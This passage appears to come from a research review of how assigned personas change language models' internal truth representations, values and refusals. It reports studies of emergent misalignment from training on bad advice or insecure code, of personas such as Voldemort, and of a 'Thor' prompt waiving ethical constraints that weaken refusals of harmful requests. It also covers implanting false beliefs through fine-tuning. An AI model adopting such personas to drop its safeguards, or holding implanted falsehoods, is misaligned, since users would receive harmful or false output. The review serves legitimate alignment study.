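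Inferring an unstated belief is harder than repeating a stated one. Rivière and colleagues found that Pythia models of every size they tested performed at chance on stories where the reader has to work out what somebody believes. Pythia-1B's belief head may therefore help only when the prompt states the belief.

Patching and ablation give better evidence of cause than a classifier does, because they change the calculation and measure the result. But a patch shows only that a value matters for a particular pair of prompts, and other components may carry the same information or compensate when one is missing. Setting a head to zero can also put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use. Poonia and Jain avoided much of this problem by changing only a word or two, but that also limited them to very small effects.

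None of these studies patched a model while it was playing someone with a stated false belief. An experiment could give a model three versions of the same prompt: "You are James, who believes that antibiotics treat malaria", "James believes that antibiotics treat malaria", and one that doesn't mention James. Each would end by asking for the real treatment for malaria, for use outside the role. If the first two versions caused the same errors and strengthening the same heads corrected them, failed separation would be the likely cause. Errors that appeared only in the role and resisted the correction would suggest adoption. A truth probe could then test whether the model now represented the false claim as true.

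## Whether a role-playing model comes to treat the role's beliefs as true

To test whether a role changes what a model represents as true, researchers need claims that are certainly false and that the persona would certainly accept. For most personas, no such claims are available. A survey can show how many Democrats favour a policy, but a preference is neither true nor false, and nobody knows which scientific facts Voldemort would dispute. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) solved this problem in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* by having models play people from the past.

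Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted in 1882 that light travels through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether. Physicists later abandoned the idea, and a capable language model has learned that they did. The period therefore determines what the persona should say, and modern science determines what the model should say for itself. The researchers sorted claims in both ways, as in these examples for Darwin:

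| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | Light travels through the aether | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between accepted falsehoods, such as the aether, and rejected falsehoods, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth. Both kinds are false today and cover similar topics, so they should differ only in whether the figure would endorse them. If playing a role just made the model careless about facts, its treatment of both kinds should change equally.

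Ten of the 15 historical personas were real people, from Herodotus to Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of each kind for each persona, about half on the persona's own field and half on general beliefs of the period. The model may have been wrong in places about what these people believed. Such errors would make accepted and rejected falsehoods harder to tell apart, so they would probably make the effects look smaller.

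### Four ways to give a model a persona

Sturgeon and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the tests on Qwen 3 8B, both well behind the frontier by 2026. They used four methods:

- A system prompt described the person, the period, the manner of speaking and the limits of the person's knowledge.
- Up to 32 examples in the prompt gave biographical questions and answers without naming the person.
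- Fine-tuning used 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 had written in character. The questions were the same for every persona and included "What is a smell that takes you back somewhere?"
- Character training used a longer procedure from Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, which combines feedback based on written principles with generated text in which the model reflects on its own character.

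Maiya and colleagues built their procedure to shape the Assistant's personality, and their example characters ranged from humorous to malevolent. Theirs is the only one of the four methods designed to give a model a lasting character.

According to a judge model, Llama's answers embodied the persona 100% of the time with the system prompt, 98.4% after fine-tuning, and 50.4% with 32 examples. So if the prompt and the fine-tuning don't change what Llama represents as true, it can't be because Llama failed to play the part.

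For comparison, the researchers also tested models with emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on narrow harmful material. Most of these models had learned from examples of bad medical advice, rather than from insecure code as in the experiment described earlier.

### Testing belief from the inside and the outside

The study's truth probe is a logistic regression. While the network reads a statement, the probe takes the list of internal values $h$ at one layer and computes a score

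$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

The researchers chose $w$ and $b$ so that simple true statements scored high and simple false ones scored low. They then put the scores on a common scale:

$$z = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}$$

The bars mark the average scores of known false and known true statements, so $z$ is 0 for a typical falsehood and 1 for a typical truth. If false statements average −2 and true ones average 3, a role that raises the score of the aether claim from −2 to −1.75 raises its $z$ by 0.05. The researchers call such a rise a lift.

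They took their two behavioural tests from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which studies how deeply a model believes a false fact implanted in it. Slocum and colleagues look for three signs of depth: the model uses the fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents genuine knowledge.

In the challenge test, the model states a false claim, and the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model classifies the model's response as defending the claim, withdrawing it or hedging. In the reasoning test, the user asks a follow-up question whose answer depends on whether the claim is true, and the judge checks whether the model's answer is consistent with the claim.

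### What changed in Llama 3.3 70B

| Training | Lift | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary fine-tuning barely moved accepted falsehoods, and the model usually withdrew them when challenged. Playing Darwin, it first asserted that the aether fills all of space, then backed down while staying in character, saying "I confess I am no physicist".

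This retreat might be accurate role-play. The researchers' prompt describes Darwin as modest and willing to admit uncertainty, and the real Darwin might well have deferred to experts on physics. But the fine-tuned models defended 64.9% of the true claims that their figures accepted, so modesty doesn't explain all of the difference. Comparing claims within each figure's field with claims outside it would help test this explanation, since Darwin had less reason to give way on geology than on light.

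Character training had a larger effect. The model defended most of the accepted falsehoods and denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. A character-trained Darwin therefore disputes later discoveries as well as repeating Victorian errors. With fine-tuning or a prompt, the probe did not score truths significantly lower when the figure would have rejected them.

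The row for emergent misalignment is not directly comparable with the other two because the researchers tested emergent misalignment on different claims. They used 13 sets, each with 200 pairs of true and false statements. Some sets covered atrocity denial, conspiracy theories and the endorsement of violence, and others were controls on topics such as which city is the capital of France.

The 0.28 is the average of only the two sets that moved the most, denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The average over all 13 sets is about 0.11. The rates of defence and reasoning also cover other sets. Models with emergent misalignment often defended false versions of ordinary facts, although the lift for those claims in Llama was 0.01.

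The misaligned Llama defended only 35% of the true statements that the researchers had it make, so general stubbornness doesn't explain its firm defence of ordinary falsehoods. Perhaps training on bad advice taught the model to keep giving wrong answers once it had given one, which would produce that defence without changing what the model represented as true.

The amount of training doesn't explain the contrast with ordinary fine-tuning either. The researchers also trained one model on 7,049 examples written in character as Ada Lovelace and another on the same number of examples of bad medical advice. The Lovelace model had a lift of 0.17 and defended 3.3% of its false claims, compared with 0.44 and 45.8% for the model trained on bad advice. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona fine-tuning points the model at a character it already contains, whereas emergent misalignment gives it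 a different worldview. Under the persona selection model, emergent misalignment would have changed the Assistant itself.

### How a large gap can go with a small lift

Another of the study's measures seems to contradict these small lifts. It compares how far the role moves accepted and rejected falsehoods:

$$\text{protection gap} = \Delta_{\text{accepted}} - \Delta_{\text{rejected}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the probe's score from the no-persona baseline. In Llama the gap was 0.86 for the system prompt and 0.93 for fine-tuning, and it was positive for all 15 personas with both methods. On the scale from 0 to 1, a rise of 0.93 would bring a typical falsehood's score close to that of a typical truth.

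But the gaps use the probe's raw scores, which have no fixed upper limit, and a gap can be positive even when both kinds of claim move towards false. At one layer, the system prompt lowered the scores of falsehoods that the figure would endorse by 0.91 and those of falsehoods that the figure would reject by 1.88, a gap of 0.97. The endorsed falsehoods' scores fell less, but these claims still didn't score as true.

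The system prompt lowered the scores of obvious truths even more, by 2.38. Darwin had no reason to doubt those, so the general fall probably comes from the added text in the prompt and is weak evidence about belief. Only the difference between kinds of claim shows that the model distinguishes what Darwin would accept from what he would reject, but a model that merely predicts his answers would have to make the same distinction.

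Character training produced a smaller gap (0.56) than the other two methods, even though the character-trained model defended its claims far more often. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to how deeply a model has taken on a belief. Fine-tuning may have contributed little to its gap of 0.93, because the fine-tuned models ran with the persona's system prompt, which produced a gap of 0.86 by itself.

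In Llama, part of the effect doesn't depend on the right persona. With 32 biographical examples, one calculation gave a gap of 0.88. Replacing the examples with facts about the other historical figures still gave a gap of 0.67, and encyclopedia-style facts gave about 0.33. A mixture of old biographies may be enough to suggest a speaker from the past. In Qwen, only the matching biography produced a positive gap, so the control worked better there.

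### Reasoning from a claim that still reads as false

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's later answers were consistent with an accepted falsehood 34.5% of the time, more than twice as often as the model defended one. Yet the lift was only 0.05, so a role can evidently affect a model's reasoning without a matching change in what the model represents as true. To work out what would follow if the aether existed, a model only has to assume that it does, as a novelist assumes the rules of an invented world.

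Slocum and colleagues found something similar with false facts unrelated to a persona. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt written to make such facts as convincing as possible, for example that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model used the facts when it wrote code or estimated quantities. But it often gave them up when a second model argued against them or when it was told to say what it actually believed.

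Implanted facts lasted better when the researchers fine-tuned the model on tens of thousands of generated documents, such as textbooks and news articles, that presented the facts as true. The model kept to most of them through a debate, though facts that contradicted basic science held up less well.

Passing a behavioural test is weak evidence of belief. The LessWrong post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* tested Llama 3.3 70B with a prompt telling it to pretend that honey spoils quickly and to answer every question as if it did. The prompted model scored 100% on four published tests of belief, higher than a version fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about honey spoiling. It scored almost as well when it was also warned that it had just learned something false.

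Failure on such tests is more informative than success, because a model that can pretend perfectly could defend the aether every time without believing in it. The 14.2% defence rate therefore suggests that the persona models neither held the belief nor acted it out very thoroughly. The Assistant's knowledge was probably affecting the role, as it seemed to when models answered surveys as Kenyans or Jordanians. The 62.3% rate after character training is harder to interpret, because either a deeper belief or a more committed performance could produce it.

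One way to separate belief from performance is to change the model's persona. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a test in which researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 documents that said Qwen3 holds a false belief and made clear that the belief is false. One such belief concerned the role of lipoic acid in an enzyme. If the model had come to accept the falsehood, it should have asserted it whatever name it was given.

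The model adopted the false beliefs that the documents attributed to Qwen3 mainly when the system prompt said that it was Qwen3, and most often when the prompt told it to role-play Qwen3. It adopted harmful falsehoods, such as one about when a toxic gas can form, much less often. When the documents were only in the prompt, the model reported that Qwen3 held the belief but did not act on the belief. The researchers had expected a stronger effect and regard the result as mostly negative. They add that even "You are Qwen3" may work as an instruction to imitate the documents' version of Qwen3.

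### What a truth probe may be measuring

The case against deep belief in ordinary role-play relies heavily on the probe, but a probe trained on true and false statements may have learned to detect something that tends to accompany truth rather than truth itself. Accepted falsehoods are usually plausible and fit a coherent account of the world. The aether, for example, gives light waves something to travel through. A role might make such claims more expected without making the model treat them as any more true.

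Sturgeon and colleagues checked this in several ways. Before the models took on any role, accepted falsehoods scored slightly lower than rejected ones (−1.10 and −0.97), so the probe was not already biased towards them. The researchers also trained a second probe to tell accepted from rejected falsehoods. It was right 95.2% of the time, but its direction was almost unrelated to the truth probe's, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. When they removed this second direction from the character-trained models, 61% of the effect remained in Llama and 78% in Qwen.

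These checks make it unlikely that the truth probe simply detects what a historical figure would say. The probe could still be detecting plausibility, because a role could change how expected a claim is along some other direction. A more direct test would compare the probe's output with the probability the model assigns to each statement's wording, with and without the role.

Earlier work gives reasons both to trust and to doubt such probes. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple facts judged answers to MMLU exam questions more accurately than probes trained on MMLU itself, so they had learned something more general than the style of their training sentences. But *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that a statement's score often changes when it appears with text that should have no bearing on its truth. A long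 description of Victorian England could have the same effect.

The researchers trained the probe on plain sentences but applied it to conversations, which contain extra markers and a system prompt. To check that it still worked, they put known true and false statements into the chat format. At layer 56 of Llama, the probe ranked a random true statement above a random false one 92% of the time. The formatting moved the scores up or down, so the researchers relied on differences in scores between claims instead of absolute values.

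At layers 24 to 30, however, the probe's ranking in the chat format fell to chance, and the 0.124 for character training comes from layer 30. The figure at layer 56 is 0.201, so the table above may understate the effect of character training, and the contrast with emergent misalignment is smaller than it looks.

The estimate also depends on which model's probe the researchers use. Character training changes the direction that best separates true from false statements, so the 0.201 comes from a new probe for each trained model. With the original model's probe, the effect at the same layer is 0.04. Keeping the original direction but recalculating the average scores for true and false statements gives 0.39. All three are positive, so accepted falsehoods probably moved towards true, but how far is very uncertain. In Qwen, character training had a larger effect than ordinary fine-tuning when measured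 with the new probes (0.089 against 0.047), but a smaller one when measured with the original probe (0.050 against 0.089).

The probe and the behavioural tests agree, which supports both. Among 1,800 accepted falsehoods, the fine-tuned models defended about 7% of those with probe scores one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those with scores one standard deviation above it. However, the correlation for individual statements was only 0.21, and these scores also came from layer 30. If the probe can't rank true statements above false ones at that layer, something else, such as plausibility, may predict which falsehoods the models defend.

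### Conversations that reverse the probe

In some conversations, the internal measure of truth changes much more than it did for Darwin. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly using Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model conversations in which it appeared to have already taken a role, followed by a yes-or-no question and each possible answer in turn. A probe scored whether the network represented each answer as factual.

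In one conversation, the model talked about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. By the end, wrong answers to questions about these subjects scored as more factual than right ones. The model's accuracy on the same questions fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

A simple probe reversed as soon as the conversation included a statement that it was "opposite day" and a few examples of opposite answers. The researchers therefore trained their main probe on opposite-day answers as well, so that it would track factual truth instead of whatever answer the situation called for. The chakra conversation reversed the main probe too.

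Lampinen and colleagues nevertheless read the reversal as role-play. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores reversed at every turn to match the side the model was playing, which a lasting change of belief would not do. Stories that the model had supposedly written as fiction produced much smaller changes, so seeing the false content was not enough by itself to cause the reversal.

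The small lift for historical personas and the reversals in Gemma don't necessarily conflict. A persona prompt that describes Darwin doesn't mention the aether, whereas in the chakra conversation the model spent several turns asserting the ideas the questions were about. The studies also used different models and probes, and the question of machine consciousness has no agreed answer. A useful test would have a historical persona argue for the aether over a long conversation and apply both probes after every turn.

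If a probe's truth scores can reverse whenever the speaker changes, a high score doesn't establish that the model has adopted a belief outside the role. The score may only reflect how the network has organised its information around the current speaker. Measuring how long such a change lasts after the role ends requires a separate test.

Findings on false facts in prompts conflict in a similar way. When Slocum and colleagues used convincing prompts to present false facts to a model, standard truth probes classed most of them as true, although the model gave them up under pressure. Probes that the researchers trained specifically to distinguish false facts from true ones could identify the prompted falsehoods.

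Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, got the opposite result with a different tool. They translated the middle layers of Qwen3-8B into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms became more common when the prompt simply stated a false fact. The results might differ because the model was smaller, because the prompts were plainer, or because the original model in this test was reading answers that another model had written.

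They then trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document stating its fact at the top. After this training, the model treated even new false facts in the prompt much like true ones. On simple questions, it acted on a new fact without mentioning the prompt 86% of the time, up from 9%. It still gave up these facts more readily under pressure than a model trained on one particular fact did. Whether a model treats the information in a prompt as true therefore depends partly on its training, and the same could apply to persona prompts.

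### From scientific errors to social bias

The aether is a convenient test because its existence is a factual question, but most of the biases in persona experiments are not errors about physics. Sturgeon and colleagues excluded subjective and unfalsifiable beliefs because a truth probe needs statements with a definite answer. Their instructions for writing accepted falsehoods allowed outdated social assumptions, but the published averages don't separate these from the scientific claims.

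The tests of emergent misalignment come closer to social bias, because one of the 13 sets contained claims that race determines intelligence or that women are worse at mathematics. Emergent misalignment moved these claims towards true by 0.13 in Llama 3.3 70B, 0.25 in Qwen 2.5 14B and 0.05 in Qwen 3 8B. Narrow training on bad medical advice can therefore affect how a model represents a prejudice. The result doesn't show that playing a prejudiced person has the same effect, because these models weren't given such a role.

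The historical method could test that directly. Many educated Victorians thought women were less capable of science, so researchers could compare that claim with another false claim about women that the same people rejected. For the model that refused exam questions in 2023 while playing a disabled person, researchers could test the claim that physical disability prevents people from doing mathematics. If that claim's score rose under the persona, the refusals would look less like a bad prediction of how a disabled person would answer.

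Status quo bias and in-group favouritism are harder to test this way because neither has to involve a false statement. A person can prefer an inherited investment, or trust a similar colleague, without believing anything a probe could score as true or false. Researchers would instead have to measure how the role changes the model's choices and its judgments on other tasks.

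## How far a persona changes conduct and how long it lasts

Berczi and colleagues built Personascope, a June 2026 work in progress, to count how often a persona changes what a model does. In that work, four versions of Voldemort gave the same name and then behaved differently.

### Speaking as a person and acting on that person's values

Personascope tests each configuration, which is one model with one persona and one way of inducing it, on 30 items. A judge model, GPT-4.1, sorts each reply into a category from a written rubric. An item's score is the share of runs that fall into the category of interest. For example, if the model is asked to step out of character and still presents itself as the persona in six out of eight runs, that item scores 0.75.

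These items feed two overall scores between 0 and 1. The first, adoption depth, has five components: how often the model identifies as the persona, how rarely it calls itself an AI, how rarely it admits to playing a role, how well the persona holds up under pressure, and whether it takes precedence over the assistant.

The second score, value drift, has six components. Three cover harmful requests: the drop in refusals, how often the model engages with them in persona, and whether its refusals weaken over nine turns. Two measure misaligned answers to questions about values. The last records whether the model, speaking as the persona, claims knowledge the persona couldn't have.

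| Voldemort in GPT-4.1 | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, active only when a tag is present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with only the name | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System prompt with an instruction to answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The name alone produced deeper adoption than fine-tuning did, but less than half the drift. Three other wordings that told the model to stay in the role all produced drift between 0.56 and 0.66. Berczi and colleagues conclude that this instruction, not the name, makes the model act on Voldemort's values. The 2023 exam study used the same instruction in all its prompts. Some of what looks like adoption of a persona's values may therefore be the model obeying a prompt to answer every question in the role.

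Berczi and colleagues also tested personas of Stalin, Darth Vader and the scientist Curie on three models. In most configurations, the model adopted the persona's identity but its values changed little. Its values never changed strongly unless it also adopted the identity.

That second finding doesn't establish that a model has to take on an identity before its conduct changes. At least one component of value drift counts only answers in the persona's voice, so a model that never speaks as the persona can't reach the top of the scale. The sample also consists of attempts to induce a persona. A model that learned to give harmful answers by training on insecure code, without being given a persona, might well show drift without adoption.

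The Curie persona, the benign control, reached deep adoption with almost no value drift, so playing a role doesn't by itself make a model more harmful. But value drift counts only movement towards harm, so the score would stay near zero even if playing Curie made a model worse at history or led it to trust a scientist over a better-informed artist. Low value drift is therefore compatible with most of the leakage that the exam and loyalty experiments looked for.

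A menacing self-description doesn't guarantee drift either. In an earlier study by the UK's AI Security Institute, models that had become misaligned began to call themselves Thor. Berczi and colleagues brought back the Thor persona in one of these models with a system prompt that waived ethical constraints. The model gave its name as Thor in all eight runs but refused all 40 harmful requests. Its adoption depth was only 0.51, because it tended to slip back into acting like an assistant.

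### Differences between models, and between questions

Llama-3.3-70B reached an adoption depth of 0.96 with a system prompt, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.35. Claude rarely refused the questions about its identity, but it more often answered them as the Assistant. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's character and safety training suppresses other personas. This is plausible, but they compared finished models and could not vary the training.

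The scores also depend on how the test questions are worded. One probe told a model fine-tuned as Voldemort to step out of character and describe its situation. The model scored 0.80 with a leading version of the question and 0.00 with an open one, so the leading wording produced the whole effect. A similar rewording lowered another score, the rate at which Voldemort explained away knowledge he shouldn't have, from 0.94 to 0.55. Berczi and colleagues use the open versions for their main results.

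The choice of judge mattered much less. When Claude Haiku 4.5 re-scored four of the Voldemort configurations, adoption depth changed by no more than 0.01, and the highest drift score fell from 0.64 to 0.58. For most configurations, each score is based on only eight samples, so small differences between scores mean little.

In the comments, a reader doubted that a two-sentence prompt can match fine-tuning, because other research had found large differences between the two on adversarial prompts. The results for the historical personas somewhat support this objection, since only character training made Llama defend most of the personas' false beliefs. Adoption depth measures how firmly a model keeps an identity, and a model may keep a name more firmly than the opinions that go with it.

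### Moral opinions in fifteen models

Voldemort is an extreme case, and safety training probably targets characters like him. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) tested 15 models from six families with a more varied set of 100 personas. Each persona answered the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people to rate moral considerations and statements from 0 to 5. The items cover harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers asked every question ten times, each time in a fresh conversation.

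They define susceptibility as how much the ratings differ between personas. If $\mu_{pq}$ is persona $p$'s average rating on question $q$, then

$$S = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{q} \mathrm{SD}_p(\mu_{pq})$$

where the standard deviation is taken over the personas. If half the personas rated every item 2 and the other half rated it 4, $S$ would be 1. The actual values ran from 0.66 in GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Individual personas moved the ratings a long way. Averaged over the models, one persona raised the score for purity from 1.95 to 4.40.

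Their other measure, robustness, measures consistency. It is $R = 1/\bar\sigma$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the average standard deviation when the same persona answers the same question repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 108 and the least robust models about 3.3, a ratio of 33. The reciprocal exaggerates this gap. In rating points, a typical answer varied by about 0.01 in Claude and 0.3 in the least robust models. In all 15 models, answers varied more when the persona changed than when the same persona was asked again.

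Costa and colleagues found that a model's family explained 96% of the variation in the logarithm of robustness, while its size had no systematic effect. They infer that robustness comes mainly from the later stages of training, which differ between companies. Susceptibility varied much less and did not differ by a statistically significant amount between families, so they attribute it to the original training on text, which is similar for all families.

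The second inference is weaker. With only 15 models in six families, the test could easily have missed a real difference (p = 0.137). All the models also received the same 100 descriptions. If those descriptions imply a certain range of moral views, any model that reads them competently will produce a similar spread, whatever its training.

Claude Haiku 4.5, which largely resisted becoming Voldemort, had a susceptibility of 0.75, close to the middle of the group, so it evidently doesn't resist expressing an ordinary persona's moral opinions. The two results are compatible because a model answering the questionnaire gives the persona's opinion, and it may only be predicting what the persona would say. Costa and colleagues did not test whether the personas changed how the models acted. They have no human ratings for the same personas, so a susceptibility of 0.75 could be too high or too low.

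### A hundred rounds in the same role

Nearly all of these tests, like the 2023 exam study, measure a persona at the start of a conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tracked eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* and the computer HAL 9000, through conversations of 102 rounds, each a message and a reply. The seven models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and six open models with 4 to 49 billion parameters, all since overtaken by newer models.

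The researchers used two kinds of dialogue. Persona-directed dialogues were interviews about the character's childhood, work and hopes. Goal-oriented dialogues used requests that real people had made to language models, such as one for a shortbread recipe or a travel plan for Lyon. In both, the persona prompt stayed in place throughout and instructed the model not to reveal that it was an AI, even if asked.

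To see how behaviour changed, the researchers cut each dialogue off at ten evenly spaced points, from an empty history to the full conversation. At each point they added a test question to a separate copy of the history, so one test could not influence the next. They also ran the same dialogues without a persona as a baseline with an equally long history.

| Measure | Persona-directed dialogues | Goal-oriented dialogues |
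|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the character | Significantly lower only in the last rounds | Significantly lower from round 7 |
| Quality of answers to general requests | Rises towards the baseline | Rises, then falls, as the baseline also does |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Rises to the baseline or above | Rises towards the baseline |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Rises | Falls |

As the characters faded, the models' scores on a personality inventory moved away from the characters' and closer to the baseline scores of the same models without a persona. In a separate analysis of wording, the number of patterns that distinguished persona answers from baseline answers had fallen by 41% by the end of the conversations. Every conversation fitted within the models' limits on input length, so the models still had the persona prompt throughout. The characters also faded in larger models, but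 less.

The refusal results are the most reliable of these, because the judge model and a human rater agreed almost perfectly on what counted as a refusal (a kappa of 0.96). Their kappa was only 0.12 on the quality of general answers, so the apparent recovery in quality is doubtful. In a stricter test, where a program checked whether each answer obeyed a constraint, personas were less accurate than the baseline in most rounds, and length made little consistent difference.

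Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that a growing conversation dilutes the persona description. The difference between the two kinds of dialogue suggests that the content of the conversation also matters. After 50 answers about recipes and travel, the model is continuing a transcript that contains a lot of ordinary assistance, whereas an interview keeps adding text in the character's voice.

Evidence from fiction fits this explanation. In *ANIMASK*, models that replayed whole stories with an explicit persona did not typically decline, and their average scores for the character's knowledge, relationships and traits stayed between 87 and 96 out of 100. Without the persona prompt, a model could at first infer the character from earlier scenes, but drifted from it as the story went on. A persona can therefore last a long time when both the prompt and the task continue to require it.

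### What fading implies for leakage

If a persona's bias fades as the persona does, leakage should shrink over a long conversation, and shrink fastest in practical work, where it would do the most damage. The refusal results partly support this, since the characters at first made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, but most of that effect disappeared. A test that asks one question in a fresh conversation may therefore overestimate how much a persona affects the fiftieth task in a long session.

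But nobody has shown this for a social bias. A model playing Gaston can stop speaking like him while some other effect of the persona remains. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not test for stereotypes, favouritism or framing effects, and their personas were characters from films, books and television rather than members of a political party or religion.

A biased answer may also make the next one more likely. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) tested this kind of carryover for refusals, flattery and invented facts, without using personas. At each turn, the model either shows the behaviour or doesn't. The researchers added the probability of continuing to show it to the probability of continuing not to:

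$$P(+ \mid +) + P(- \mid -)$$

If earlier turns made no difference, the chance of showing the behaviour would be the same $p$ whether or not the model had shown it before, and the sum would be $p + (1-p) = 1$. The average was 1.31, so models tended to keep doing what they had done earlier. If the same holds for a persona's bias, a moderator that has labelled 20 posts while playing a partisan could keep labelling with that bias after it stops sounding partisan.

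A return to default behaviour is also hard to measure, because the default can change during a conversation. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) copied real programming sessions at several points and asked the model unrelated questions in each copy. Nobody had assigned a persona in these sessions. A model might deny having a favourite programming language in a new chat but name one after hours of work. In 17 of 23 models, the usual assistant manner was weaker after the programming session than after meaningless text of equal length, by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

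This shift often appeared by Ding and colleagues' first measurement and didn't grow steadily afterwards. A short exchange reminding the model how to behave usually reversed it, though control exchanges suggested that any similar interruption would have brought much of the benefit. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which tracked the model's internal activations, found only slight drift in conversations about coding and much more in those about therapy and philosophy. GPT-5 simulated the user in these conversations, so they may have lacked whatever changes a model over hours of real work. Either way, a researcher who compares round 80 of a role with a fresh chat could mistake the effect of a long conversation for that of the persona.

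### Taking the persona away

Fading happens while the persona prompt is still in place. To test whether a role still affects the model afterward, a researcher has to remove the prompt mid-conversation and keep the transcript. Because of a software fault, Fraile Navarro (2026) came close to this test in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*

Fraile Navarro ran a personal agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, which received automatic "heartbeat" messages with instructions to check for anything that needed doing. One day the agent began to refer to Paul as somebody else. The software had included the persona in the system prompt only on the first turn, so on every later turn the model received the whole conversation without the instruction to be Paul.

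In the experiments that followed, the agent first received between one and 15 heartbeats and then a message from a person. None of the 20 sessions failed when the persona was in the system prompt on every turn, but 37 of 40 failed when it was there only on the first turn. In the failed sessions, the agent treated Paul as a third party, didn't recognise that the user was talking to it, or answered with the code for an uneventful heartbeat. A single heartbeat was enough to cause these failures, and restoring the persona prompt reversed them.

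Some agents seemed to recover after the user corrected them. When Fraile Navarro asked 18 of these agents, "who am I talking to right now?", only one put Paul first, compared with all 17 agents that still had the persona prompt. He had revised the scoring after the raters disagreed about answers that mentioned both Paul and Claude, but the original scoring gave a similar contrast, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

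When agents talked with a person about Paul's life instead of receiving heartbeats, none of the 20 treated Paul as somebody else after the prompt disappeared. The transcript can apparently sustain a role for at least a turn. However, this result relies on visible signs. In another experiment, ten agents showed no visible sign of a change, and then all identified themselves as Claude.

The study covers one model in one piece of software. The remaining system prompt was for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so when the agent lost one identity, it may have had another to fall back on. The experiments measured only who the model said it was, so they don't show whether it still judged things as Paul would.

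Jia, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Complex Behaviors*, measured something closer to an attitude. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, one extreme of a personality trait, held one round of dialogue, and then told it to adopt the opposite extreme. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model scored 1.0 when it was given low openness to experience from the start, but 2.3 when it had first been given high openness.

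Jia and colleagues call this a residual effect of the earlier personality. But they added the second instruction without deleting the first, so the model had two contradictory instructions. A score between the extremes could be a compromise between them, and is weak evidence of what would remain if the first instruction were removed.

No one seems to have directly tested how much bias remains after a persona is removed. The moderation task would suit such a test. A model could play a committed partisan while labeling posts for 20 turns, then label new posts under a written policy with the persona prompt removed. Any remaining bias would have to come from the transcript. A second version could keep the in-character conversation but delete the partisan labels. If the bias disappeared only in this version, the model was probably copying its earlier labels; if it remained, the character itself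 would more likely be the source. Both versions would need to be compared with an equally long conversation without a persona.

A persona fine-tuned into a model's weights can be limited to certain conversations, even though it can't be removed by deleting a prompt. Berczi and colleagues trained one version of their Voldemort persona to depend on a tag, and its adoption depth was 0.59 with the tag and almost zero without it.
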